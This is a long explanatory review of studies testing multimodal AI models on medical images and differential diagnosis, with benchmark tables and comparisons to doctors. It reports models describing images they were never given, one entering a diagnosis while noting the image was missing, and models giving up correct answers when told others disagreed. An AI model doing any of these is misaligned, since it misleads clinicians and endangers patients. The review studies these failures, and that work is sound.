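RadLE's cases are deliberately hard, while radiologists spend most of their day on common findings and normal scans. Every image in the first version contained something to diagnose, so that version can't measure how often a model would raise a false alarm.

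### Where along the way a reading fails

Reading an image involves recognising the body part, noticing what is abnormal and working out what the abnormality means. Two studies scored these steps separately, and in both the models were best at recognising the body part and worst at working out what the abnormality meant.

*Multimodal Large Language Models for Cystoscopic Image Interpretation and Bladder Lesion Classification* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four models interpreted 401 images from cystoscopy, in which a urologist looks inside the bladder with a thin camera. Three urology residents rated each part of every answer from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it.

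| Part of the answer | o3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | MedGemma-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomical site | 4.13 | 4.06 | 4.10 | 2.45 |
| Findings | 3.69 | 3.54 | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Reasoning about the lesion | 2.94 | 2.89 | 2.70 | 1.62 |
| Diagnosis | 2.79 | 2.75 | 2.61 | 1.48 |

The first step, identifying the site, was easier than it looks because 329 of the 401 images showed the bladder. A model that always answered "bladder" would have named the right organ 82% of the time. The residents were satisfied with o3's answer on the site in 84.5% of cases, though they may have expected more than the name of the organ. The drop from 76.0% satisfactory for findings to 48.2% for diagnosis is more informative, because it means that in more than a quarter of cases o3 described the image acceptably but gave an unsatisfactory diagnosis.

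Some of those diagnoses may not be possible from a single image. Urologists often need a biopsy to tell one bladder lesion from another, and two experts decided the correct answers by looking at the same images. Shih and colleagues also chose many rare and difficult lesions, so the models would probably do better on images from an ordinary clinic.

In a separate test, the models sorted 113 images of tumour-like lesions into seven classes. o3 got 40.7% right. It assigned 58 to papillary urothelial carcinoma, a common bladder cancer, but only 20 of those belonged there. The other 38 included 14 of the 17 rarer cancers and 11 of the 12 papillomas, which are benign. Many of these mistakes would not affect the next decision, because a urologist would biopsy all three types of lesion. o3 was right about whether to take a biopsy 73.5% of the time.

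Models can also look accurate by calling almost everything abnormal. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 99.7% of the abnormal cystoscopy images but recognised only 10.3% of the normal ones. It was right on 82.3% of images overall, only two points more than the 80.3% it would have scored by reporting a lesion every time. o3 detected fewer of the abnormal images (92.0%) but recognised 73.1% of the normal ones.

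The ultrasound study shows a similar decline with a newer model. In *From Anatomy to Pathology*, Fettahoğlu, Ak and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 92 textbook images of the kind emergency doctors take at the bedside. The model was given each image twice, once alone and once with a short code for the position of the probe, such as "RUQ" for the right upper part of the abdomen. The second version is the fairer test because a doctor holding the probe always knows its position.

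| What the model had to identify | Fully correct, image alone | Fully correct, with probe position |
|---|---|---|
| View | 58.7% | 88.0% |
| Anatomy | 47.8% | 82.6% |
| Disease, or its absence | 35.9% | 48.9% |

As expected, the code helped most with the view and the anatomy, because it narrows down which organs could be in the picture but gives little information about whether they are healthy. Even with the code, GPT-5.6 Sol missed or mislabelled the disease in 26 of 58 abnormal images and reported a disease in 16 of 34 normal ones, so an emergency doctor couldn't rely on it either when it reported a disease or when it reported none.

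Both errors might be less common in live use, because a still image doesn't show the heart beating or the lung sliding against the chest wall, as live ultrasound does. On the other hand, these were clean textbook images that the model might have seen in training, which would make the test too easy. Fettahoğlu and colleagues ran each image only once per version and had no doctors read the images.

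The written reasoning of GPT-5 on RadLE gives examples of what can go wrong at each step:

- **Missing a finding.** GPT-5 overlooked a ureterocele, a swelling where the tube from the kidney enters the bladder, that was obvious to radiologists.
- **Inventing a finding.** In the same image it reported many cysts in two normal kidneys and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease.
- **Misplacing a finding.** It noticed a cyst in the middle of the chest but not that the cyst was inside the heart.
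- **Misinterpreting a finding.** It saw that a collarbone was raised, which pointed to a dislocation at the top of the shoulder, and diagnosed a dislocation of the main shoulder joint.
- **Ignoring its own findings.** It described overinflated lungs on a chest X-ray and then called the X-ray normal.

Datta and colleagues describe missed findings as especially common, but they don't report how often each error occurred. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect how it reached its answer. For example, a model may describe cysts because it has already chosen polycystic kidneys as the diagnosis.

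### Diagnosing from microscope fields

CaseScope is the most detailed recent test of pathology images, and it includes models from 2026. It has 436 teaching cases from a Chinese image library for trainee pathologists, with a median of five fields of view each, and another 800 cases from 88 published atlases. The two sets together cover 843 diagnoses, from common inflammation to rare cancers. All the tissue has the standard pink and purple stain. The prompt usually names the part of the body the tissue came from but, unlike LiveClin's questions, gives no other history.

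Zhang and colleagues tested four proprietary models and 28 open ones. When asked to name the disease without answer options, the proprietary models gave the exact diagnosis in 30.3% to 60.6% of the teaching cases and the open models in 2.1% to 30.0%. These figures may be slightly low, because a pathologist who regraded 297 answers gave an average mark of 0.49, against 0.32 from the automatic grader.

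Other tasks tested parts of the diagnosis. Among the open models, Qwen3.5-9B did best with multiple-choice options and Patho-R1-7B, a model trained on pathology, did best without them. The table shows these two and the proprietary models.

| Model | Right diagnosis from ten options | Right in all ten orders | Malignant or pre-invasive cases called harmless | Right grade, in every order | Statements about the tissue judged correctly |
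|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78.3% | 61.7% | 11.4% | 79.5% | 93.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.4% | 49.3% | 19.4% | 61.4% | 92.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.0% | 39.0% | 10.3% | 54.5% | 83.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 57.3% | 31.9% | 33.6% | 56.8% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50.6% | 17.9% | 45.1% | 36.4% | 81.5% |
| Patho-R1-7B | 36.2% | 7.1% | 11.1% | 29.5% | 36.1% |

The most dangerous of these errors is calling a cancer harmless, which Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in about one case in nine. But a model can have a low rate of this error because it overdiagnoses cancer. The open model Qwen2-VL-7B made the error in only 3.3% of cases because it labelled 89.9% of the benign and non-tumour cases as malignant or borderline, much as Gemini 2.5 Pro reported lesions in nearly every bladder.

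The last column shows results for the easiest task, which has a 50% chance of guessing right. The model reads a statement such as "single-file cords of small cells infiltrate the tissue" and decides whether it is true of the case. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 92.9% of the statements correctly but gave the exact diagnosis far less often. As in the bladder study, models seem better at recognising features than at working out which disease they indicate. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the statements tell the model what to look for. The proprietary models also judged 64% to 83% of the statements correctly without seeing the images.

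When the models were wrong, they picked a classic look-alike (a disease that pathologists are known to confuse with the right one) more often than chance would predict. The ten options included a look-alike in 178 of the teaching cases. If errors had been spread evenly over the wrong options, about 15% would have landed on a look-alike. The actual share was 27% for the open models and between 33% and 45% for the four proprietary ones. The better models therefore made more of their mistakes in ways that a pathologist might recognise.

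### The rotation test

The third column of the table comes from a test of whether the model picks the same diagnosis when the answer options are reordered. Suppose adenocarcinoma is option A of ten for our patient's biopsy. The researchers repeat the question with the same images and options, moving every option along one place each time, until adenocarcinoma has occupied all ten positions. An answer counts only if the model picks adenocarcinoma all ten times.

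The test is good at exposing guessing. A model that always answered "C" would be right in one order out of ten, so its ordinary accuracy would be 10% and its rotation score would be zero.

The rule resembles all-or-nothing scoring. If Claude Sonnet 5.5 had an independent 78.3% chance of being right in each of the ten orders, it would get all ten right in about 9% of cases. It got all ten right in 61.7%, so in most cases it recognised the disease wherever the answer appeared. Qwen3.5-9B was right half the time on a single attempt, but it was right in every order for only 17.9% of cases. Much of its single-attempt score came from cases it got right in some orders and wrong in others.

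The open models gave the same diagnosis in all ten orders, correct or not, in only 0.2% to 21.8% of cases. Even the most consistent model changed its answer at least once in more than three quarters of cases, though nothing about the patient had changed.

Because of this instability, a single multiple-choice score can make a model seem more dependable than it is. The instability would look different in practice, since hospitals don't ask for a diagnosis from ten lettered options. A hospital could use a similar check by asking the same question several ways and sending the case to a pathologist if the answer changes.

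### Models and pathologists on the same slides

Zhang and colleagues also asked eight doctors, two at each level of experience, to name the disease in 120 of the teaching cases and then choose from the ten options.

| Reader | Exact diagnosis, no options | Right diagnosis from ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained pathologists | 77.5% | 86.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.5% | 77.5% |
| Third-year residents | 65.0% | 77.9% |
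| Second-year residents | 52.5% | 68.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 46.7% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.5% | 75.8% |
| First-year residents | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.2% | 62.5% |
| Patho-R1-7B | 36.7% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.5% | 53.3% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 performed like a third-year resident, about nine or ten points behind the fully trained pathologists. GPT-5.6 Sol was close to a third-year resident when given answer options and close to a first-year without them. A pathologist has to come up with the diagnosis unprompted, so the column without options is the better guide.

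Each group had only two readers, so a difference of a few points means little. The pathologists themselves missed nearly a quarter of the exact diagnoses, partly because the standard stain alone is enough for an exact diagnosis in only 194 of the 436 teaching cases. For most of the others, the stain is only suggestive, and a pathologist would normally confirm the diagnosis with further tests.

Scores fell when the images came from another source. On the 347 diseases in both the library and the atlases, the proprietary models did 13 points worse on the atlas cases in the rotation test. Zhang and colleagues had expected the opposite, because atlas pictures are chosen to be typical. Atlas cases have fewer fields, but that can't be the whole reason, since the proprietary models lost 15.4 points even when both sources had two fields. The printed pictures may be of poorer quality, and the wrong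 answer choices also differed. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so the benchmark is better evidence of which model is more accurate than of how accurate any of them would be in a particular hospital.

It is also unclear how well models combine several fields. On the teaching cases, showing the open models only the field with the highest magnification changed their rotation scores by between −7.1 and +2.1 points. Leaving out the line naming the body part lowered the scores of 25 of the 28 models, by up to 9.4 points. On atlas cases with three or more fields, the additional fields mattered about as much as that line. The team didn't repeat the experiment with the proprietary models, which may use the extra fields better.

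### Systems trained for medical images

All these results are for general models, which can attempt any question about any image. Hospitals also use systems trained for one job, such as marking polyps during a colonoscopy. A polyp detector can't write a report or explain its output, but it was trained for its task on large numbers of labelled images. Shih and colleagues point out that such detectors have helped doctors find more polyps in randomised trials, which is stronger evidence than any benchmark score. Fettahoğlu and colleagues cite two studies in which a system built for the task outperformed general models, one on heart tracings and one on radiology images. The weakness of general models at reading scans is therefore not evidence that all AI systems are weak at it.

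Multimodal models with extra training on medical images fall between the two, and can still answer any question. CaseScope allows a direct comparison of one of these models, Patho-R1-7B, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model of the same size.

| Task (teaching cases) | Patho-R1-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the disease without options, with half marks for a related one | 34.7 | 11.7 |
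| Right diagnosis from ten options | 36.2% | 28.1% |
| Right in all ten orders | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Statements about the tissue judged correctly | 36.1% | 63.0% |

The pathology model was about three times as good at naming diseases, but it was hardly more stable and much worse at judging statements. It scored 36.1% on judging statements, below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because many of its answers were in a form the scoring program couldn't read, as at least one was. Training on pathology seems to have taught it to recognise more diseases without making it better at following instructions.

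Size and overall quality mattered more than medical training. Without answer options, Patho-R1-7B was about level with GPT-5.6 Luna (33.5) but far behind Claude Sonnet 5.5 (64.2), a general model. Another medical model, MedGemma-27B, came last on every part of the bladder images, although Shih and colleagues note that it is probably much smaller than the proprietary models it was compared with. The Decoder reports that medically trained models in RadLE 2.0 attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. A hospital that wants help with one well-defined task, such as finding polyps, has good reason to look first at a system built for it, but the label "medical" on a general-purpose model is not enough reason to choose it over a stronger one.

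## Why do models fail when they must combine images with a patient's story?

A specialist diagnoses our 63-year-old patient by combining her CT scan with her cough, weight loss, smoking and a clear chest X-ray from four years ago. Suppose a multimodal model receives all of this, along with an old note reading "probably pneumonia", and wrongly diagnoses pneumonia. This error has four plausible explanations, and each leads to a different prediction.

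| Explanation | What happened with our patient | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't detect the finding | It missed the mass | A written description of the scan should correct the answer |
| It lacks the knowledge to interpret the finding | It described the mass but didn't connect it with cancer | A written description should help little |
| It lets the text override the image | It detected the mass but followed the note | Misleading text should overturn answers that the model gets right from the image alone |
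| It can't join scattered evidence | It read the scan and the old X-ray correctly but didn't conclude that the mass was new | A summary that joins the findings should help more than separate descriptions |

More than one explanation can be true, and one can cause another. For example, a model that reads scans badly will do better if it relies on the notes.

### How an image becomes tokens

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, so a multimodal model has to turn an image into similar lists. It usually divides the image into small squares, or patches. A vision encoder, a separate neural network, produces numbers that describe the patches, and a projection layer converts these into the form the language model uses for words. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard design. In the models studied, the image tokens come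 before the user's question, and the language model processes both together.

An image can lose fine detail before it reaches the language model. Suppose a chest X-ray covers 43 cm and software shrinks it to 768 pixels across. Each pixel then covers about 0.56 mm, so a 3 mm nodule is about five pixels wide. If the encoder divides the image into patches 16 pixels wide, each patch covers about 9 mm of the chest, and the nodule fills less than a tenth of the patch's area. The encoder uses the same list of numbers to represent the nodule, a piece of rib and some blood vessels.

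Information can also pass through the encoder without affecting the answer. In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, on photographs of skin diseases. They also tested its encoder alone, by checking which disease name best matched the encoder's numbers for each photo. The encoder was right more often than the full model on all four sets of photos, by an average of 10.3 percentage points. But on three of the four sets the encoder was wrong more than 70% of the time, so the language model can't be the only source of error.

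Part of the problem was difficulty connecting a disease's name with its appearance. MedGemma could describe lupus in words but misdiagnosed nearly all the photos of lupus as a common skin cancer. On one set of photos, adding a description of each disease to the list of options raised accuracy from 16.7% to 24.0%. Generic text of the same length made no difference, and attaching the descriptions to the wrong diseases lowered accuracy to 12.7%.

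### Removing the image

As the Japanese radiology exam showed, models can answer many image questions from the text alone. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research removed the images from two medical journals' questions. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM), but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on those from JAMA. The team then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed required the image. Each had five options, so guessing would score 20%.

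| Model | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% |

GPT-4o has the lowest score without images because it usually declined to answer, which is what a doctor would want it to do.

The answer options seem to have helped the other models. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with diagnoses from unrelated questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%. Either GPT-5 had been inferring the answer from the original set of options, or the published questions were in its training data. With the image, the same change raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%. GPT-5 could therefore usually use the image to distinguish unrelated diseases, and many of its original errors must have been confusions between similar ones.

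Models also describe images they haven't been given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) call this the mirage effect. They asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 200 questions about missing images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. On six benchmarks, four models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy without any images.

The team also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This result is better evidence about the benchmark than about medicine, because the model could learn the benchmark's patterns from more than 570,000 practice questions and the radiologists had no such preparation.

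Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. On a microscopy benchmark, this cut GPT-5.1's score from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. Part of the fall must come from the method, which removes questions the models can guess and keeps those whose wording leads them to a wrong answer. The remaining score therefore probably understates how well the models use images.

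GPT-5.1 also did worse when told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when it answered as if the image were there. Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers from patterns in the text and another in which it forms something like a false image internally. Their evidence is that simple classifiers could detect mirage-like answers from the internal activity of two open models. But they counted an answer as mirage-like if the model gave nearly the same answer without the image, which could also happen when the model had read the image properly.

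A patient's age, sex and race can determine which disease a model invents. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) told three models that an image was attached when there was none, and asked each for a diagnosis 100 times for every type of patient. Claude Opus 4.7 diagnosed melanoma 94 times when a 65-year-old white man asked about a "skin mole", but declined every time when he asked about a "skin lesion". GPT-5.4 diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 77 of 100 responses about a non-existent chest X-ray of a 32-year-old Black man. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always declined.

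In 62 of its 94 melanoma answers, Claude wrote in the explanation that the image was missing but still entered a disease in the diagnosis field. Hospital software that reads only that field would record a diagnosis based on no evidence.

Mirages depend partly on how the question is asked. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, by replacing 183 images with a plain grey one. No model reported a finding, and all nine asked for a better image, which the instructions explicitly allowed. Training can also reduce mirages. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) used it to cut the mirage rate of two open models from about 65% to 12% and 7%.

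Doctors can't reliably detect a mirage by challenging the answer. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) tested a model on 60 questions from an Italian medical exam by telling it that others had agreed on a different answer. The model gave up 94.4% of its answers when it had the real image and 98.1% when it had a blank one. It detected the blank image on 35 questions but declined to answer only four to six.

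These experiments show that models can answer without an image, but not that they ignore images when they have them. Testing whether they do requires changing the image.

### Swapping the image or erasing the finding

Gu and colleagues took 40 NEJM questions and replaced each image with one that fitted a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The team sees these drops as evidence that the models rely on memorised links between images and answers.

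The result is also evidence that the models use images. GPT-5 followed the new image about half the time. If it had ignored the images, it would have repeated its old answers and scored close to zero. The team acknowledges that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret. In some cases, the patient's history may also still have fitted the old diagnosis better.

In their chest X-ray study, Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether open models changed their answers because of the image or at random. They asked the models whether a particular finding was present, then swapped in another patient's X-ray. When the new patient differed on that finding, the three multimodal models that used the image best changed 48–54% of their correct answers. When the new patient had the same result, the answer should have stayed the same, but these models still changed 22–26% of their correct answers.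 Another medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" to every question.

Two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 of these cases, while the AI systems scored between 50% and 73%. This comparison is fairer than most because the radiologists and the AI systems read the same images. But it included only two radiologists, used yes-or-no questions about single findings, and left out the leading proprietary models.

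Swapping one X-ray for another changes more than the finding, so Gurram and colleagues erased only the lesion, using software that fills the gap with imitation tissue. They also made a control version of each image by editing an area of the same shape elsewhere and leaving the lesion alone. The nine models answered correctly on 83–89% of images that still contained the lesion. When the lesion had been erased, the models still reported the finding on 41–62% of images.

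The models reacted to the lesion. Erasing it raised the share of images on which they reported no finding, or referred the case to someone else, by 27 to 47 percentage points more than the control edit did. But they reported nothing on a blank image, so they must often have reported a finding because of something else in the picture, perhaps the surrounding tissue, an instrument or a remnant of the lesion.

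Incomplete erasure explains some of these answers. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist checked 36 of the erased images and could still see the finding in 16. On the other 20, the models reported the finding 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32–56%). The problem therefore persists on properly erased images, though 20 images is a small sample and more radiologists are still reading the set.

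Gurram and colleagues tested three models at higher image resolution and the problem remained, so shrinking the images can't be the main cause. A small model trained on edited images wrongly reported only 9.6% of erased lesions as present, but on unedited colonoscopy frames with and without a polyp, it did no better than before the training.

### When the text contradicts the image

Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, tested how models respond when text and image conflict. They used 1,000 cases, each with a chest X-ray and clinical text, and asked models whether the patient was normal or abnormal. They then replaced either the text or the X-ray with that of a patient who had the opposite result.

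| What the model received | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray and matching text | 83% | 83% |
| Text only | 83% | 83% |
| X-ray only | 67% | 68% |
| Original X-ray, contradictory text | 18% | 17% |
| Original text, contradictory X-ray | 82% | 82% |

The right answer was always the original patient's, so the models scored well in the last row by following the text even though the X-ray supported the opposite answer. A model that ignored the X-ray and interpreted the text correctly 83% of the time would score 17% with contradictory text, almost exactly what both models scored.

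Following the text was reasonable, since it gave the right answer more often than the models' own reading of the X-ray. If GPT-5 couldn't tell which of its readings were correct, its best policy would have been to follow the text every time. Its reliance on text could therefore be a result of poor image reading. Adding the X-ray brought no improvement over the text alone, which is a clearer failure because doctors take X-rays to get new information.

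An older experiment is better evidence that the text itself can mislead a model. In *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions*, Buckley and Manrai (2023) added mild suggestions of a wrong diagnosis to the text. Accuracy fell sharply even in cases that the models had answered correctly from the image alone, so poor image reading can't be the whole explanation in those cases. But the models were from the generation of GPT-4 and Gemini Pro 1.0, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

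The best models can at least disregard irrelevant text. When Restrepo and colleagues added five unrelated reports, such as one on a knee X-ray, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86% to 84% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 86% to 85%. The accuracy of LLaVA 1.5, an older open model, fell from 79% to 66%. Text that contradicted the image affected GPT-5 and Gemini much more than the number of documents did.

### Replacing the image with an expert's description

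If a model can't detect findings but can reason about them, a written description should improve its answers. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Medical thinking with multiple images*, using 720 difficult Eurorad cases with an average of eight images each. Models chose from five diagnoses for each case, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 57.2%.

Four models then received the radiologist's summary of the findings, and their accuracy rose by 41.5 to 50.5 percentage points. GPT-5 improved by 42 points, from about 46% to about 88%. It therefore had enough medical knowledge to diagnose most of these patients once it had the findings in words.

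Short expert notes on individual images also helped a great deal, but the summary added another 8 to 15 points. The simplest interpretation is that most of the gain came from knowing what each image showed, and a smaller part from having the findings joined together. The summary may also have contained hints, as in Kim and colleagues' test on written Eurorad findings. The team had removed cases that several text-only models could solve from the patient's history, which would make the images more important than in an average case.

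Models did worse when they worked from their own descriptions, and GPT-5 lost 7 to 9.5 points when it first wrote notes or a summary. In the skin study, by contrast, MedGemma was more accurate when asked to describe the lesion before diagnosing it. It also declined more often when the researchers had covered the lesion, with the rate rising from 12% of images to 72%. A description probably helps if it draws attention to something the model can recognise, and does harm if it adds an error that the model then relies on.

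Two medical experts checked 202 steps of the models' reasoning on 50 of the Eurorad cases and found errors in 44 of the steps. They attributed 77% of these errors to misunderstanding an image and 23% to faulty reasoning. A model used as a judge checked more cases and attributed 24% of faulty steps at least partly to wrong medical knowledge, so that is also a problem, but a smaller one than misunderstanding images.

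In *Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used ordinary hospital reports instead of teaching cases. In the summer of 2025, they tested DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o on 301 patients with surgically confirmed diagnoses. The models received no images, only written information added in three steps: first the radiologist's findings and basic patient details, then the patient's main complaint or history, and then laboratory results. The table shows the range of the three models' accuracy in naming the disease.

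| Organ | Findings only | With complaint or history | With laboratory results too | Original radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 64–68% | 69–72% | 72–76% | 81% |
| Lung | 69–75% | 70–78% | 70–72% | 87% |
| Breast | 65–68% | 65–66% | 64–66% | 60% |

For liver disease, every model improved at each step, but the improvements were too small to rule out chance. The models did not improve steadily for lung or breast disease. The written findings may already have contained much of the useful information, or the models may have made poor use of the rest.

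The comparison with radiologists is unfair to both sides. Zhang and colleagues took the radiologists' diagnoses from the original reports, and those radiologists had seen the images and weren't limited to the information in each step. But the scoring put the radiologists at a disadvantage on breast disease, because they often report a level of cancer risk without naming a specific disease, and Zhang and colleagues counted such reports as wrong. When the task was only to tell benign from malignant breast disease, the radiologists scored 92% and the models 75–81%.

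The lung results suggest that detection is only part of the problem. Even when given the radiologists' written findings, the models were 9 to 18 points less accurate than the radiologists at naming the disease. The models may have interpreted the findings less well, or the radiologists may have noticed things they didn't write down.

Models can match radiologists on musculoskeletal cases when both have only the text. In Bosbach, Montazeri and colleagues (2026), *Consensus-Level and Cluster-Adjusted Evaluation of a Large Language Model for Diagnostic Extraction*, ChatGPT-4.0 and ten human readers diagnosed 23 bone and soft-tissue cases from written reports. ChatGPT answered each case ten times and was right 95.7% of the time, against 86.5% for the readers. The majority answer was right in 22 of the 23 cases for both ChatGPT and the readers.

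The readers were experienced, and eight of the ten specialised in this field, but nobody had to read an image. Every case had the same six diagnoses as options. The cases came from a public teaching collection, so some of them may have been in ChatGPT's training data. Twenty-three cases are too few to rank a model above radiologists, and ten answers from one model aren't equivalent to answers from ten independent readers.

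### Coherent reasoning from wrong findings

A model can misread the images and still give a well-organised explanation. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested this in *A Source-Grounded Framework for Constructing and Evaluating Progressive Multimodal Diagnostic Dialogues* (August 2026) by turning 24 internal medicine case reports into staged dialogues. The model first received the patient's history, examination and routine laboratory results. It then interpreted the images one at a time and received the most revealing test results just before its final diagnosis.

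| Measure | o4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Image findings, F1 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Image findings, precision | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Image findings, recall | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Final diagnosis, F1 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Factual accuracy of the reasoning (1–5) | 3.00 | 2.88 |
| Coherence of the reasoning (1–5) | 4.54 | 4.29 |

The models mentioned about 40% of the findings in the published report, but most of what they described did not match it. A doctor reading the dialogue would see an orderly argument and little sign that many of its observations might be wrong.

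The F1 scores understate the models' performance. A published caption mentions only the findings its author considered important, so a model that correctly described something else in the picture lost precision. Even dialogues that the researchers generated from the reports scored only 0.67 on image findings. Language models also did the scoring, without formal checks by clinicians. Both tested models date from 2025 and are among their developers' smaller versions, so the scores don't show what the best models of December 2026 can do.

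The final diagnoses were poor even though the models had received the most revealing test results. Some of this could be due to strict scoring, which required details such as the cause or subtype of a disease. The models may also have failed to revise an early mistake about an image or not known what the test results meant.

### Which explanation has the most support?

The best-supported explanation is that models often fail to identify the right finding in the image. This explains why they do much better when an expert describes the images, and why they report lesions that are no longer there. Alibaba's *RadSight* (2026) also attributes the failures to basic visual perception. Its developers improved results by training a model on 8.37 million examples focused on perception, though that much extra training could have helped in other ways too.

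It is less clear why models miss the finding. The skin study suggests that the encoder sometimes captures information that the language model doesn't use, but the direct comparison covered only one small model. Developers could run the same test on their leading models by checking whether a missed lesion is detectable in the encoder's output. If it is, a better encoder wouldn't solve the problem.

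Missing medical knowledge is a weaker explanation for failures in radiology, since models do well when the findings are written out. It may matter more in pathology, where the models in CaseScope were much better at judging statements about the tissue than at naming the disease. Researchers could separate missing knowledge from failure to detect findings by giving models a description of only what is visible, written by a radiologist or pathologist who doesn't know the diagnosis. If models still did badly, they would probably lack the knowledge to interpret the description.

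There is good evidence that text can override images, but we don't know how often poor image reading is the underlying cause. Repeating Buckley and Manrai's experiment on current models would help settle this. Researchers would first find cases that a model reliably gets right from the image alone, then add a misleading note. If the model changed its answer, the text would be the cause, rather than poor image reading.

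Researchers have done the least direct testing on the difficulty of joining evidence. Models gain 8 to 15 points when given an expert's summary, which suggests that this difficulty matters, but a summary can also add interpretation. A cleaner test would give a model the same written findings in one document, then spread across five or ten. For our patient, it would show whether a model given both the mass and the clear X-ray can work out that the mass is less than four years old.

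## Are models good or bad at differential diagnosis?

Two recent tests had opposite results. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 vignettes, short written patient cases. Differential diagnosis was the models' weakest task, with failure rates that often exceeded 80%. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, found that models often name the right disease in some of the hardest cases that doctors publish. Their benchmark, CPC-Bench, uses clinicopathological conferences from the New England Journal of Medicine, in which an expert reasons through a case before learning the diagnosis.

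| | Vignette test | CPC-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work | 377 difficult cases published from 2015 to 2025 |
| Models | 21, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro | GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and others |
| Answer | All the options that apply from a fixed set | Ten ranked diagnoses in the model's own words |
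| Counts as right | Every correct option and no incorrect one | The final diagnosis anywhere among the ten |

The same model could produce both results. If it listed the specialist's five conditions for our 63-year-old patient but added sarcoidosis, which isn't in the answer key, its answer would count as correct on CPC-Bench but wrong in the vignette test.

### Naming the disease in hard cases

On CPC-Bench's text tasks, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 76% and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 71%. CaBot, a system that Buckley and colleagues built by giving o3 a search tool for medical abstracts, scored 81%. These scores also cover choosing tests, finding citations and answering 1,869 multiple-choice questions, so they are not rates of correct diagnosis. CaBot found 54% of the citations and o3 found 27%, which may explain much of CaBot's lead.

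Another task comes closer to measuring diagnosis. The models received each case as a series of events, such as the months of symptoms at home before admission, and made a new list of ten possible diseases after each one. o3's list included the right disease in 27% of cases after the first event and about 55% after the fifth. GPT-4o went from 24% to about 39%. No doctors did this task, so we don't know how many of the diseases anyone could have suspected after the first event.

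Doctors use normal findings to rule out diseases, but removing these findings from the cases lowered the accuracy of the models' first-choice diagnoses by only two or three points. Either the models make little use of normal findings, or the abnormal ones were usually enough to identify the disease.

The team also gave CaBot, now running on GPT-5.4, the referral letters of 72 patients whose illnesses earlier doctors had failed to diagnose. It named the specific disease or gene in 46 cases (64%), but some letters already mentioned the diagnosis. CaBot named it in eight of the 26 cases (31%) where the letter didn't. For many of the 72 patients, the answer counted as correct was only the leading hypothesis of the specialists who reviewed the records. Still, a correct suggestion in about three cases out of ten could be valuable to patients who have gone years without a diagnosis.

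### What the 80% failure rate measures

The vignettes have select-all questions about the differential, which tests to order, the final diagnosis, treatment and miscellaneous topics. Models received each case in stages and answered in free text. Medical students matched the answers to the options, with one student grading each answer. Rao and colleagues ran every model three times and gave full credit only for an exact match.

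The researchers also left optional reasoning modes off, so the results may understate what the same models can do in normal use. Models optimised for reasoning still did better, averaging 0.76 on the study's summary score, against 0.67 for the others.

That summary score, called PrIME-LLM, comes from a radar chart with one axis for each of the five question types. A model's accuracy on each type is a point on that axis, and joining the points makes a pentagon. PrIME-LLM is the pentagon's area divided by the area for a perfect model.

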